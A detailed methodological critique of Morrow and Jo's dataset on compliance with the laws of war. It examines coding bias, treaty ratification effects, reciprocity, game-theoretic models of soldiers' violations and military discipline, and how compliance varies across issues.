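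Sometimes a side had no chance to break a rule. The war between Hungary and its Allied opponents in 1919 took place entirely on land, so it has no scores for conduct at sea. The same is true of 80 of the 222 possible records on that issue. But a side with even a few aircraft counts as able to bomb civilians. Ethiopia therefore gets credit for restraint against Italy in the 1930s, as does North Korea against the United Nations forces. Morrow acknowledges that neither could do much to retaliate from the air. He and Jo also assumed that every state could have produced gas.

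### Whose records survive

The data quality score rates how much reliable evidence exists but doesn't account for which side produced it. In August 1945, Japanese officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. Historians know who gave the orders and how the killings happened because a war crimes commission tried the officers and convicted 25 of them in 1948. Nobody held a comparable trial over the American fire raid that had destroyed 22 per cent of the city's buildings two months before the killings.

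If trials and captured files expose losers' crimes more thoroughly than winners', losing states will look worse in the data than they were. This could contribute to Morrow's finding that losers comply less. Secretive governments that leave no evidence may look better than they were because of the standard values used in such cases.

As their main safeguards, Morrow and Jo prefer academic histories and give more weight to well-documented records. They also note in the dataset where a score depends on inference. These steps do not correct a bias that all the available sources share, and Morrow proposes no separate adjustment for archives that victors or Western states control. He does acknowledge gaps in particular cases. The earliest North Vietnamese atrocity against civilians in the data, from December 1967, is the earliest he could verify, and he says he would be surprised if it was the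 first.

### One score for a whole war

A single score can hide a change of policy. Early in the First World War, France's use of gas was limited and decentralized, and its violations were minor. From the Battle of Verdun in 1916, French gas use became centralized, heavier and clearly illegal. Because the coders gave priority to the most common conduct, they based France's score on the period after Verdun, so the score does not reflect the earlier restraint.

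Whole-war scores also make it hard to tell reciprocity from coincidence. Morrow compares the two sides' levels of compliance in 1,066 records, counting each pair once in each direction. The levels match in 580 records, or 54 per cent. If the two sides' conduct were unrelated, about 33 per cent of records would match, given the overall distribution of levels. But 158 of the matches are cases in which neither side used chemical or biological weapons. Each side may have feared the other's response, or neither may have wanted to use the weapons. A test of reciprocity therefore has to allow for differences between issues, as Morrow's main analyses do.

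A dated list of every violation would have let Morrow trace each response, but he and Jo judged such a list impossible to compile for more than a few cases. Instead, they recorded the date of each side's first violation where they could find it, and used the last day of the month when they knew only the month. The draft is inconsistent about what this date means. In one passage, Morrow says it marks the first major violation if a side committed both major and minor ones. In another, he says it marks the first violation even if it was minor. For a case like France's use of gas, the two definitions could give quite different dates.

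### Judging conduct by later or unsigned treaties

Morrow and Jo judged conduct by the most recent treaties, even when states wrote them after the war in question. Only the score for legal clarity reflects the law at the time. Morrow thinks this choice makes little practical difference, because the general principles stayed much the same through the century.

Morrow counts France's internment of 45,000 enemy civilians in 1914 as an early violation. But his example of a rule against detaining enemy civilians at the outbreak of war comes from a 1934 draft convention that never entered into force, whereas his ratification variable uses the latest treaty in force when the war began. A state can therefore receive a lower compliance score for breaking a rule that did not exist when it decided which treaties to join.

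The problem is greatest for aerial bombing, which had no treaty of its own. Morrow and Jo used a draft convention written in Amsterdam in 1938, which no state signed. It treats bombing civilians or civilian installations as a major violation and misusing a safety zone as a minor one. A poor score on bombing therefore means that a state fell short of a humanitarian standard, not that it broke a commitment it had made.

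The data deliberately include aerial bombing as a test of norms without a treaty. On its own, this is a weak comparison, because bombing differs from the other issues in more than its legal status. For example, aircrews attack from a distance, and only states with aircraft can bomb. No state was ever bound by a treaty on this issue, so the data contain no cases of bombing under a treaty for comparison. Morrow repeated his main analysis without bombing and found that bombing explained part, but not all, of the worse conduct of democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty.

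### The weight of the World Wars

A world war supplies dozens of pairs of opposing states, while a war between two states supplies only one. The dataset has about 111 pairs, judging by its 222 possible records on conduct at sea, so the 44 possible pairs of the First World War would have made up a large share if Morrow and Jo had kept them all. They reduced the imbalance by removing pairs that never fought and merging joint commands.

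Records of a state's compliance toward different enemies are not independent. A single decision to use gas or sink merchant ships without warning can affect a state's scores against several enemies. Statistical tests that treat those scores as separate evidence will make a pattern look more certain than it is. Giving more weight to well-documented records may add to the problem, because historians have studied the World Wars closely and many states in those wars fought several enemies at once. But merging all of a state's enemies into one record would hide real differences, such as Germany's very different treatment of Western and Soviet prisoners in the Second World War, which is among the most useful contrasts in the data.

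Outsiders may find it hard to judge how much these choices matter. Chilton, who admires the project, complains that even readers with statistical training will struggle to follow how Morrow's 2014 book tests each hypothesis. Morrow presents seven hypotheses, then asks six questions in one version of the data chapter and five in the more technical version.

### Newer work on measurement

Later researchers have often counted civilian deaths instead of rating conduct. Christoph Dworschak and Hyunjung Park, in Articles of War's *Beyond Compliance Symposium* (2024), explain how such counts can mismeasure compliance. A false positive is a lawful death counted as a violation. An attack can be legal even if the attacker expects civilian deaths, provided the harm is proportionate to the military gain. Leaving out accidental deaths reduces false positives but creates false negatives, or uncounted violations,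 because an attacker who fails to take feasible precautions breaks the law even without meaning to kill civilians.

Some researchers count only mass killings, which are less likely to be lawful. Dworschak and Park point out that a government worried about its reputation might switch from mass killings to many smaller ones. The data would then show an improvement, and a researcher might wrongly credit international pressure with making the government comply.

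Morrow and Jo's ratings are less vulnerable to this, since a large number of small incidents can raise the frequency score. They also cover harm that death counts leave out, such as the abuse of prisoners who survive. But Morrow and Jo did not legally analyze each act, so their scores can also contain errors of both kinds. Dworschak and Park identify a further difficulty that affects every source of data: researchers have to infer compliance from the absence of reported violations.

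They see some promise in combining data on several kinds of violation, as Morrow and Jo did, and in extending detailed case studies, such as recent work mapping where bombs fell. If researchers could also date those attacks, they could begin to reconstruct the sequence of violations and responses, which a single score for a whole war leaves out.

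## Ratification by one side and by both

In the raw data, joint ratification makes almost no difference to conduct. Among the 947 records in the IILJ draft that rest on evidence, a side fully complied in 42 per cent of those where both sides had ratified the latest treaty on the issue, and in 39 per cent of the others. The difference is even smaller when only the side's own ratification is considered, with full compliance in 41 per cent of records where it had ratified and 40 per cent where it had not. Joint ratification makes a slightly clearer difference to the share of records showing low compliance or noncompliance, which is 23 per cent where both sides had ratified and 30 per cent elsewhere.

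Morrow nevertheless concludes that joint ratification matters. In his 2007 article, he says that joint ratification strengthens reciprocity and that ratification does not change how nondemocracies behave. In his 2014 book, he says that joint ratification also strengthens compliance. The detailed figures here come from the 2009 draft, and the published versions may differ in places.

An average could hide an effect if joint ratification strengthens both restraint and retaliation. Pairs that start well would then behave better and pairs that start badly would behave worse, so the changes would partly cancel out. Ratification also varies by issue. No state ever ratified a treaty on aerial bombing, for example, so comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers partly means comparing other issues with bombing.

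### How closely the two sides match

The two sides' compliance levels are correlated. They match exactly in just over half of the records and are no more than one level apart in 93 per cent. If the sides behaved independently, about 78 per cent would be that close.

The two sides' compliance matched least closely when the enemy's conduct was worst. The enemy was noncompliant in 60 records, but the side facing it was also noncompliant in only 12 of them. That side showed low compliance in 24, high in 22 and full in 2. Most sides therefore answered massive violations with milder conduct. Morrow writes that reciprocity here "is not a tit-for-tat process".

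A bitter war could also make each side brutal independently of the other. Morrow ran a test that bears on this, although he designed it to find out whether retaliation spreads from one issue to another. He calculated how far each side's conduct on each issue departed from what his statistical model predicted. If general bitterness were driving both sides, a side that treated prisoners worse than predicted should often face an enemy that treated civilians worse than predicted.

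Morrow found little sign of retaliation across issues. Of the 28 correlations between one side's conduct on one issue and the enemy's on another, five were significant at the loose 10 per cent level, when chance would produce about three. Two of the five were negative. Within a single side, by contrast, 15 of the 28 correlations were positive and significant. States that behave badly on one issue tend to behave badly on others, but their enemies seem to respond issue by issue. This evidence is weak because the model's errors are noisy and the test could miss individual cases.

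### Separating ratification from other influences

Morrow isolates the effect of ratification with ordered probit, a method for outcomes that can be ranked but have no fixed distance between ranks. In this model, each side has a hidden propensity to violate, which is raised or lowered by the model's factors and by chance. Three cut-off points divide the propensity into the four compliance levels. In the version that gives more weight to well-documented records, Morrow estimates these cut-offs at 0.70, 2.17 and 3.44, so a side with a predicted propensity of 1.5 would most likely show high compliance.

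The factors in a side's propensity to violate the laws of war include the issue, each side's ratification, whether the side is a democracy, its relative power, the intensity of the war, whether it started or lost the war, and the enemy's conduct. The effect of the enemy's conduct can depend on whether both sides have ratified. When the enemy's violations are clearly illegal and a matter of state policy, each step down in its compliance adds 0.47 to a side's propensity to violate without joint ratification and 0.77 with it.

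These coefficients imply the approximate probabilities below, assuming the compliance levels are numbered from 1 to 4. The probabilities describe how a nondemocracy would treat enemy wounded in a war of average intensity against an equally strong enemy, if it neither started nor lost the war.

| Enemy's conduct | Chance of full compliance: joint ratification | Chance of full compliance: no joint ratification | Chance of low compliance or worse: joint ratification | Chance of low compliance or worse: no joint ratification |
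|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 63% | 69% | 3% | 3% |
| High compliance | 35% | 22% | 14% | 25% |
| Low compliance | 13% | 10% | 37% | 42% |
| Noncompliance | 3% | 4% | 67% | 60% |

Joint ratification helps most when the enemy has committed a few violations but has not abandoned the rules. In that case, the chance that a side responds with frequent major violations is 14 per cent with joint ratification and 25 per cent without it. If the enemy ignores the rules altogether, a side is slightly more likely to do the same under joint ratification than without it. When the enemy complies fully, ratification makes little difference. Morrow describes the overall gain in full compliance as noticeable but not large.

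Joint ratification also seems to restrain stronger sides. They commit more violations unless both sides have ratified, in which case power has almost no effect. This is hard to explain if treaties only record what military advantage would have dictated anyway. But the result is fragile. The interaction between power and joint ratification is significant at the 5 per cent level when all records are weighted equally, only at the 10 per cent level when better-documented records are given more weight, and not at all when Morrow drops cases with standard values.

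### Working out who is responding to whom

If countries A and B respond to each other, B's conduct is partly a result of A's. A regression that treats B's conduct purely as a cause, as the ordered probit does, will exaggerate how strongly A responds.

Morrow's remedy is an instrumental variable. He predicts B's conduct from B's characteristics, such as whether it is a democracy. He then uses this prediction, in place of B's actual conduct, to test whether A's conduct follows B's. Since A's conduct during the war did not make B a democracy, the prediction should be free of A's influence.

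For this analysis he uses the full compliance score from 1 to 16. In the version weighted by data quality, a side's own score worsens by about a third of a point for each point that the enemy's predicted score worsens. All twelve versions he ran show a positive and statistically significant response.

The method works only if B's characteristics affect A's conduct solely through B's conduct, which is doubtful. A government might treat captured soldiers from a democracy well because it expects the democracy's public to put pressure on its leaders, regardless of how the democracy's army behaves. Few characteristics are usable, because both sides share the same issue and joint ratification status, and one side's relative power is the reverse of the other's. Morrow acknowledges that he had too few variables to build good instruments and could estimate only one form of reciprocity at a time.

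This limitation weakens his statement that joint ratification "roughly doubles" reciprocal responses. The doubling comes from comparing a coefficient of 0.33 in one regression with 0.65 in another, and neither regression directly compares pairs with joint ratification to pairs without it. The first averages over all pairs, including those with joint ratification. The second assumes that pairs without joint ratification do not respond to each other at all.

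### How much stronger retaliation becomes

The main text of the IILJ draft says that reciprocal responses are 28 to 162 per cent stronger under joint ratification, but an endnote breaking down this range gives the low figure as 26 per cent. The endnote measures a response by how much a side's average compliance worsens when the enemy goes from high compliance to noncompliance.

| Joint ratification compared with | Democracy's response | Nondemocracy's response |
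|---|---|---|
| Neither side ratified | 26% stronger | 43% stronger |
| Only the responding side ratified | 162% stronger | 117% stronger |

The largest figures all come from comparisons with one-sided ratification. Compared with pairs in which neither side had ratified, the increase is much smaller.

The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the model's coefficients. For a nondemocracy, ratifying alone changes the propensity to violate by only 0.01, so both comparisons in the right-hand column should show nearly the same increase, which the coefficients imply is about 60 per cent. The coefficients are consistent with the endnote's statement that retaliation is stronger under joint ratification, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

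### Pairs where one side or neither had ratified

Morrow also measures each pair as a whole, using the difference between the two sides' compliance levels and the sum of those levels. Each side's level runs from 1 for full compliance to 4 for noncompliance, so the sum runs from 2 to 8. Lower numbers are better on both measures.

| | Neither ratified | One ratified | Both ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
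| All pairs | 166 | 106 | 261 |
| Average gap | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Average combined score | 3.74 | 4.23 | 3.78 |
| Pairs where both sides committed violations | 77 | 64 | 136 |
| Average gap | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Average combined score | 5.09 | 5.34 | 4.93 |

Pairs where only one side had ratified have the worst record on every measure, and the differences are statistically significant. Pairs where neither side had ratified have much the same record as pairs where both had. This similarity fits poorly with the theory of shared expectations, which predicts weaker restraint and a looser match between the two sides' conduct when no treaty binds them.

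Part of the explanation is the mix of issues. Morrow separates issues on which ordinary soldiers can easily commit violations, such as the treatment of prisoners, from those that mostly depend on commanders or governments, such as chemical weapons. Pairs where neither side had ratified mostly concern issues that commanders control, where conduct is generally better. Within each group, conduct is better when both sides had ratified. On issues where soldiers can most easily commit violations, the average combined score is 4.40 when both sides had ratified and 5.09 when neither had. On issues that commanders control, the averages are 2.84 and 3.21.

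However, aerial bombing accounts for the whole difference on the issues that commanders control. All 80 bombing pairs fall into the group where neither side had ratified. Without them, the 39 remaining pairs in that group average 2.84, the same as pairs with joint ratification. Although 39 pairs is a small number, this means the evidence that joint ratification matters comes mainly from prisoners, civilians, the wounded and cultural property.

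Morrow counts a state as a ratifier only if it has ratified the most recent treaty in force, so "neither ratified" does not always mean that the two sides had no treaty in common. Japan, for example, had ratified the 1907 Hague convention but not the 1929 prisoners convention, so it counts as a non-ratifier on prisoners in the Second World War.

The poor record of one-sided ratification is also less certain than the table suggests. When Morrow controls for the type of issue, the difference in power, war deaths and how closely the sides' conduct matches, pairs with one-sided ratification have slightly better combined scores than pairs with no ratification, although the difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level. In a separate regression, the gap between the sides was not significantly wider either. The draft's conclusion that "unilateral restraint is not a good thing" is therefore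 risky. One-sided ratification may be more common in wars that would have gone badly anyway.

### Sides that held back alone

If norms bind states whatever the enemy does, one side should often keep the rules while the other breaks them. The IILJ draft lists 16 pairs (3 per cent of the 533) in which one side fully complied while the other showed low compliance or noncompliance.

| Issue | Side that complied, with its enemy in brackets |
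|---|---|
| Aerial bombing | Ethiopia (Italy, 1930s); Italy (Western Allies, Second World War); North Korea (United Nations forces); North Vietnam (United States and allies); Syria (Israel, 1982) |
| Conduct on the high seas | Italy (Germany, First World War); Italy (Austria-Hungary, First World War); Greece (Germany, First World War); Italy (Western Allies, Second World War) |
| Treatment of the wounded | France (Germany, First World War); United Nations forces (North Korea); United Nations forces (China); United States and allies (North Vietnam); Israel (Egypt and allies, 1973) |
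| Chemical weapons | Belgium (Germany, First World War) |
| Treatment of civilians | Syria (Israel, 1982) |

In the nine cases of bombing and naval warfare, the restrained side had little ability to retaliate because it had only a few aircraft or kept its ships where they could not attack enemy merchant vessels. Counting these cases as moral restraint would be a mistake, since a side with more bombers might well have used them.

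The wounded are different, because any army that reaches enemy wounded can kill them. Morrow thinks the restrained side in those cases decided to treat the wounded humanely despite the enemy's conduct. He also counts Belgium as a case of deliberate restraint, and possibly Syria's treatment of civilians, though Syrian and Israeli forces fought each other only in a limited area in 1982. At most seven cases were deliberate.

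A side can also lack any motive to retaliate. During the First World War, Turkey committed atrocities against Armenian civilians, but Russia did not respond in kind. Russia was trying to protect the Armenians and recruited troops from among them, so attacking civilians in return would have served no purpose.

Morrow concludes that one side rarely shows restraint when the other frequently commits major violations. But his list of such cases includes only sides that complied fully, while his definition also covers sides with high compliance whose enemy was noncompliant. He argues that even the best-disciplined armies commit some violations, so full compliance is a strict test. His comparison of the two sides' compliance levels shows 22 more pairs in which one side had high compliance and the other was noncompliant. Some of the high-compliance sides may also have been unable to retaliate, but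 leaving them out makes one-sided restraint look rarer than it was.

### Does it matter how clear the violation is?

Morrow expects a clear breach to provoke a stronger response than a disputed one, because a clear rule helps each side see when the other has broken it. His draft is inconsistent on whether this happens. In one passage he calls it surprising that legal clarity has "little real effect on reciprocity". Later he writes that states respond more strongly to clear violations than to legally ambiguous ones.

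The estimates show the expected stronger response to clearer violations only in pairs without joint ratification. In those pairs, each step down in the enemy's compliance adds 0.11 to a side's propensity to violate when the enemy's violations are in legal dispute, and 0.47 when they are definite. Under joint ratification, the figure falls from 0.96 for disputed violations to 0.77 for definite ones. Morrow gives this reversal little weight because only ten cases of violations under joint ratification were in clear legal dispute, and both sides had high or full compliance in all ten.

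The 2009 estimates do not establish that clearer rules produce stronger retaliation between states that have both ratified. In *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, Morrow (2014) set out to test legal clarity as one of the book's seven questions. A treaty may still make violations easier to identify. When violations occurred under joint ratification, at least one side committed definite legal violations in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with about half of the pairs where neither side had ratified.

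### Would ratifiers have behaved well anyway?

States choose which treaties to join. If the governments that ratify are those that already intended to comply, their good conduct is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. In *Regulating Conflict*, the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace studied how long states took to ratify the 1949 Geneva Conventions and the two 1977 protocols. Some took less than a year and others more than four decades. States that had fought wars were slower to ratify, whether they had won or lost.

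Wallace thinks these states wanted to keep their freedom to manoeuvre in future wars. If so, the states that did not ratify a treaty may have been the most reluctant to accept limits, and they might have fought more brutally whether or not they had ratified it. His evidence concerns when states ratified, not how they later fought, and many of the wars in Morrow's data predate 1949. But his findings make it unsafe to assume that ratifiers and non-ratifiers were otherwise alike.

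Morrow sees some of this sorting as how treaties work, since a state can learn from its enemy's ratification what conduct to expect. His data support the idea that ratification itself carries this information. Signing a treaty without ratifying it has no significant effect on conduct. Nondemocracies that attach reservations commit somewhat more violations than those that do not, as one would expect if their reservations reveal reluctance to comply.

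The results for nondemocracies also count against the simplest version of the selection story, in which governments that ratify would have kept the rules anyway. Such governments should keep the rules against a non-ratifier too. Yet among nondemocracies, ratifying alone has virtually no effect, whereas joint ratification lowers the baseline propensity to violate by about one point on the probit scale, before the response to the enemy's conduct is added. Democracies that ratify do show more restraint, even when the enemy has not ratified.

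But pairs of states may also select themselves, since two countries that both joined a treaty may share military traditions or each have reason to expect decent treatment from the other. Morrow's model includes relative power and the intensity of the war, but it has no variable for such ties. Chilton considers Germany's treatment of Western and Soviet prisoners in the Second World War the clearest illustration of Morrow's theory. But the Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 convention and Nazi Germany also regarded it as a racial and ideological enemy, so it is difficult to separate the effect of ratification from that of enmity.

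### How far the results extend

The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these findings. Morrow's main analysis has 1,066 observations, but they come from 533 pairs that each appear twice, and many pairs belong to the same few wars. The tables show no adjustment for this overlap, so some narrowly significant results might lose significance if he counted each war as a single source of evidence.

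The effect of ratification is also hard to separate from changes over time. By 2000, the Marshall Islands and Nauru were the only independent states that had not ratified the 1949 conventions. Most comparisons between ratifiers and non-ratifiers therefore have to come from earlier wars and from issues covered by less widely ratified treaties. Morrow's main regression does not include the date of the war, so changes in weapons, armies or the quality of historical records could affect his estimates of what ratification does.

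Chilton doubts that the theory will apply as well to future wars. He argues that Morrow developed it from the behaviour of states in the World Wars, and that wars within countries have since become more common than wars between them. He also objects that Morrow begins his analysis by dividing states into democracies and nondemocracies, although the theory's predictions do not depend on that distinction.

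Morrow had already conceded some of this in the 2009 draft. He says that he takes no position in his model on why democracies might behave differently, and that he included the distinction because other research gave reasons to expect a difference. He also warns against "simple-minded extrapolation" from twentieth-century wars to current ones. These concessions narrow his claims, but they do not show that treaties would have the same effect among states that have almost all ratified them.

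Chilton suggests that, if the theory is right, advocates should put more effort into negotiating new treaties, for example on drones or cyberattacks, because the negotiations would reveal which limits states accept now. New treaties would also provide new variation in who has joined. Researchers cannot get the missing comparison for the 1949 conventions by coding more past wars. *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* argues that the limits of observational studies had stalled progress on whether the laws of war change conduct, and Chilton used a survey experiment instead.

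## Violations by individual soldiers and errors in retaliation

A government can ratify a treaty and order its army to keep it, and some of its soldiers will still shoot prisoners or loot houses. The enemy, unaware of the orders, may think the government approved of these acts. Accidents cause the same confusion. The IILJ draft quotes a 1920 account by the legal scholar James Garner, who noted that field hospitals often stood close to the lines and that gunners could not always see the hospitals' flags. Some gunners also fired because they sincerely believed the enemy was misusing the medical emblem.

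If a government retaliates for violations that enemy soldiers committed without orders, the enemy government may treat the retaliation as a new violation and respond to it. But letting the violations pass gives the enemy government less reason to control its troops.

### How errors undo strict retaliation

Under tit-for-tat, each side starts by keeping the rule and then copies the enemy's last move. This is milder than the grim trigger of the basic repeated game, under which one error ends restraint for good. If both sides play tit-for-tat and no errors occur, they keep the rule forever.

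Suppose that in each round each side has a 5 per cent chance of doing the opposite of what it intends. If A's troops break the rule by mistake, B retaliates in the next round, A retaliates in the round after that, and the two sides continue to take turns violating the rule until another error interrupts the pattern. That error might return both sides to compliance, or it might leave both violating the rule in every round.

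Let p be the chance that a side keeps the rule in one round. The chance that its enemy keeps the rule in the next round is

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

In the long run, the chance that a side keeps the rule settles at p = 0.5, so two sides that both want restraint keep it only half the time. From a perfect start, restraint falls to 67 per cent after ten rounds and 56 per cent after twenty. Lowering the error rate to 1 per cent slows the decline but does not change the long-run figure.

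Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that a side sometimes keeps the rule by mistake as well as breaking it by mistake. If errors only turn restraint into violation, restraint shrinks by 5 per cent each round and eventually disappears.

Forgiveness repairs most of the damage. If each side ignores one violation in three, chosen at random, the chance of restraint in the next round becomes

0.05 + 0.9[p + (1 − p)/3] = 0.35 + 0.6p

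and the long-run figure rises to 87.5 per cent. It is still 86 per cent if errors only produce violations.

But a side can forgive too much. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), an enemy that cheats once gains 2 points. If it then returns to restraint and the other side retaliates, it loses 3 points in the next round. If the other side retaliates two times in three, the expected loss is 2 points, so even an enemy that values future points as much as present ones only breaks even. Any more forgiveness would make occasional cheating profitable. A government that cannot tell errors from deliberate violations therefore has to choose between retaliating too often and encouraging the enemy to cheat.

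### The soldiers' own game

Tit-for-tat treats an army as a single player. Morrow also models the battlefield as many separate encounters in which one soldier meets one enemy soldier and both decide simultaneously whether to follow the rule. The armies are so large that the same two soldiers will almost certainly never meet again, so neither can punish the other for breaking it.

Soldiers differ in their reluctance to commit atrocities, t, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. T is the temptation to violate, such as the value of loot. V is the payoff to a soldier who keeps the rule while his enemy breaks it. A soldier's payoffs are:

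| | Enemy keeps the rule | Enemy violates |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier keeps the rule | 0 | V |
| Soldier violates | T − t | −1 |

If a share x of the enemy violates, a soldier who keeps the rule can expect xV. One who violates can expect −x + (1 − x)(T − t). The least reluctant soldiers violate first, so when both armies behave alike, the soldier who is exactly undecided has t = x. Setting his two payoffs equal gives

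x² − (2 + T + V)x + T = 0

With T = 0.3 and V = −1.2, the solutions are 0.5 and 0.6. Universal violation is also an equilibrium, because a soldier who expects every enemy to violate gets −1 by violating and −1.2 by holding back. The same soldiers in the same war can therefore settle at 50, 60 or 100 per cent violators, depending on what they expect of each other. (The numbers are invented and far too high for most armies.)

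Only 30 per cent of the soldiers would break the rule against an enemy certain to keep it. In the best of the three outcomes, another 20 per cent break it only because they fear meeting an enemy who will. American medics in the Second World War behaved somewhat like this when they armed themselves after repeated German attacks. Morrow counts their arming as a breach of their protected status.

The 60 per cent outcome is a tipping point. Suppose soldiers expect the enemy to behave as it did in the last round. If they expect 55 per cent of enemy soldiers to violate the laws of war, the share who violate falls back toward 50 per cent. If they expect 65 per cent, the share rises to 67 per cent, then 71, then 79, and then everyone violates. A burst of atrocities, or just a rumour of one, could push an army past the tipping point.

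A small change in how badly victims suffer can also remove the better outcomes altogether:

| Payoff to a soldier who keeps the rule against a violator | Share of soldiers who violate, when T = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% on both sides, or 30% on one side and none on the other |
| −1.2 | 50%, 60% or 100% on both sides |
| −1.3 | 100% on both sides |

At −1.3 the equation has no real solution, so universal violation is the only remaining outcome. A treaty that led soldiers to expect restraint could steer them to the 50 per cent outcome at −1.2, but at −1.3 it could not help unless it also changed the payoffs.

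This game complicates the evidence for reciprocity because it shows that two armies can end up with matching records even if no soldier has retaliated, since each soldier is protecting himself against what he expects the enemy to do. Morrow finds that the two sides' treatment of prisoners is correlated. Some of that correlation could come from soldiers' fear and some from government decisions, and a single score for a whole war cannot separate the two.

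### Why an army may choose not to monitor

Courts-martial could in principle change the soldiers' payoffs. In Morrow's model of discipline, the army announces a probability p of catching each violator, and a soldier who is caught loses 1. A soldier facing an enemy that keeps the rule now violates only if t is less than T − p. The army gains from each soldier who complies, loses from each one it has to punish (since it can no longer use him), and pays pD for monitoring, where D is the cost of detection on that issue. Its payoff, for any p up to T, is

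(1 − T + p) − p(T − p) − pD

The army does best with either no monitoring or just enough to deter everyone (p = T). It gets 1 − T with no monitoring and 1 − TD with p = T, so full monitoring is better when D is below 1 and no monitoring is better when D is above 1. If T = 0.3 and D = 1, the army gets 0.70 with either option but about 0.68 if it sets p at 0.15, because it then pays for investigators and still loses soldiers to punishment.

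A government can thus prefer restraint and still not monitor its soldiers for violations. Violations are hard to detect because armies depend on reports from soldiers, who are often reluctant to inform on comrades. The model's all-or-nothing result oversimplifies, since real armies prosecute some offenders and ignore others. The model also leaves out any penalty the enemy might impose for lax discipline, which would give the government another reason to monitor.

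Combining the two models shows that discipline can also deter violations driven by fear. With T = 0.3, a 30 per cent chance of punishment deters even the least reluctant soldier when every enemy violates, provided that V is above −1.3. If victims fare worse than that, he prefers to violate and risk a court-martial.

Retaliation can also damage discipline, so a government that orders reprisals may get more violations than it ordered. The IILJ draft quotes a 2005 *New York Times Magazine* article in which Pittard, an American commander in Baquba, Iraq, said his unit was "not into reprisals". He feared he would lose control of his men if he gave them too much leeway. Neither the repeated game nor the battle model includes this risk.

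### The ranking of issue areas

If individual violations are a large part of the problem, compliance should be worst where any soldier can break the rules, as Morrow predicts. The eight issue areas below are in order from best to worst compliance in Morrow's statistical model, which controls for other influences such as ratification and the intensity of the war. The combined score again runs from 2 (best) to 8 (worst).

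| Issue area | Who can usually commit a violation | Pairs | Both sides complied fully | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Governments and high commands | 102 | 77% | 2.49 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | Local commanders | 34 | 38% | 3.29 |
| Conduct on the high seas | Ship captains | 50 | 24% | 3.56 |
| Aerial bombing | Pilots and their commanders | 80 | 25% | 3.39 |
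| Cultural property | Soldiers | 33 | 3% | 4.18 |
| The wounded | Soldiers | 59 | 3% | 4.24 |
| Prisoners of war | Soldiers | 85 | 7% | 4.64 |
| Civilians | Soldiers | 90 | 2% | 5.09 |

The order fits the prediction well. Soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it, whereas any soldier with a rifle can kill civilians, who can rarely strike back. The difference in compliance between chemical weapons and the treatment of civilians is the largest effect in Morrow's model, at roughly one full level. Morrow again reports in his 2014 book that compliance varies with how much opportunity individuals have to commit violations.

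The middle of the ranking is less certain. Compliance does not differ significantly among armistices, conduct at sea and bombing, or between the treatment of prisoners and civilians. The safest conclusions are that compliance is clearly best for chemical weapons and worst for the treatment of prisoners and civilians.

Part of the contrast comes from the standard values used where evidence is missing. These assume some violations against prisoners, civilians and the wounded but none with gas, so a pair with even one standard value on prisoners can never appear in the table as full compliance by both sides. When Morrow drops every case with a standard value, the order of the eight issues stays the same, but compliance on prisoners is no longer significantly worse than compliance on the wounded.

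Morrow judged the scope for individual acts from the nature of each issue rather than measuring it separately in each war. The data contain hundreds of records but cover only eight issues, and the issues differ in many other ways, so the ranking provides much less evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

### Individual acts and state policy

The data contain 562 records with violations. The coders attributed the violations in exactly half of these records to individuals acting against state policy, and those in the other half to a definite or probable decision by the state.

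| Source of violations | High compliance | Low compliance | Noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 187 (67%) | 90 (32%) | 4 (1%) |
| State | 119 (42%) | 105 (37%) | 57 (20%) |

Of the 61 records of noncompliance, 57 involved state policy. Undisciplined soldiers can make full compliance almost impossible, but governments are usually behind the worst conduct. The coding may exaggerate the role of state policy, because coders without documents may infer from the scale of an enormous atrocity that somebody must have ordered it.

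The estimates show little difference between how states respond to violations by individual soldiers and how they respond to violations by the enemy state. When the enemy's violations are clearly illegal and both sides have ratified the treaty, each step down in the enemy's compliance raises a side's propensity to violate by 0.82 if individuals were responsible and 0.77 if the state was. The difference is not statistically significant, although the IILJ draft concludes that states respond more strongly to individual violations. A difference in either direction would be plausible. Governments might forgive individual acts and save retaliation for deliberate policy. They might instead retaliate more for individual acts, because a government that has already decided on atrocities may ignore retaliation, while one that merely neglects discipline might respond by punishing its own soldiers.

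In a separate analysis of pairs under joint ratification, the two sides' records match more closely when individuals committed the violations on both sides than when both states ordered them. This seems to support that conclusion, but records of individual violations would match more often even if neither side was responding to the other, because nearly all of these violations fall into two compliance levels, while state violations are spread over three.

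### What treaties can do where commanders have control

Morrow thinks that the effect of ratification depends on who controls the conduct. On the four issues where individuals have little scope to act on their own, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of pairs where both had ratified (59 of 104) and in 37 per cent where neither had (44 of 119). He infers that treaties make a first violation less likely on these issues. Once violations occur, joint ratification does not improve compliance.

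However, the 80 bombing pairs distort this comparison too. Both sides complied fully in 24 of the other 39 pairs, or 62 per cent, slightly better than under joint ratification. The apparent benefit of joint ratification comes from the difference between bombing and other issues.

On the four issues that soldiers control, full compliance by both sides is very rare with or without a treaty. It occurred in 5 of 157 pairs with joint ratification and 1 of 47 where neither side had ratified. On these issues, the better combined scores under joint ratification, described earlier, reflect fewer or milder violations. This roughly matches the soldiers' game, in which a treaty improves expectations but cannot remove the soldiers who commit violations anyway.

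### Whether retaliation stays within one issue

Errors would be far more dangerous if retaliation spread between issues. The murder of a few prisoners could then lead to gas attacks, and violations would spread from issues where governments have little control over their soldiers to issues where they have good control. Morrow argues that separate treaties act as firewalls that confine retaliation to the issue where the violation occurred.

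His evidence is that one side's unexplained conduct on an issue is almost unrelated to the enemy's conduct on other issues. The strongest of the 28 correlations, between cultural property and conduct at sea, is −0.165, whereas retaliation would produce a positive correlation.

Within a single side, the stronger correlations roughly separate rules that governments control from rules that depend on soldiers' conduct. States that comply unexpectedly poorly with the rules on bombing also tend to comply poorly with those on gas and war at sea. States that treat prisoners badly tend to treat civilians and the wounded badly too. Morrow suggests that a government willing to break one centrally controlled rule may see little reason to keep the others, while poor discipline affects everything soldiers do. But compliance on bombing and on the treatment of civilians is also correlated, so the division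 is not exact.

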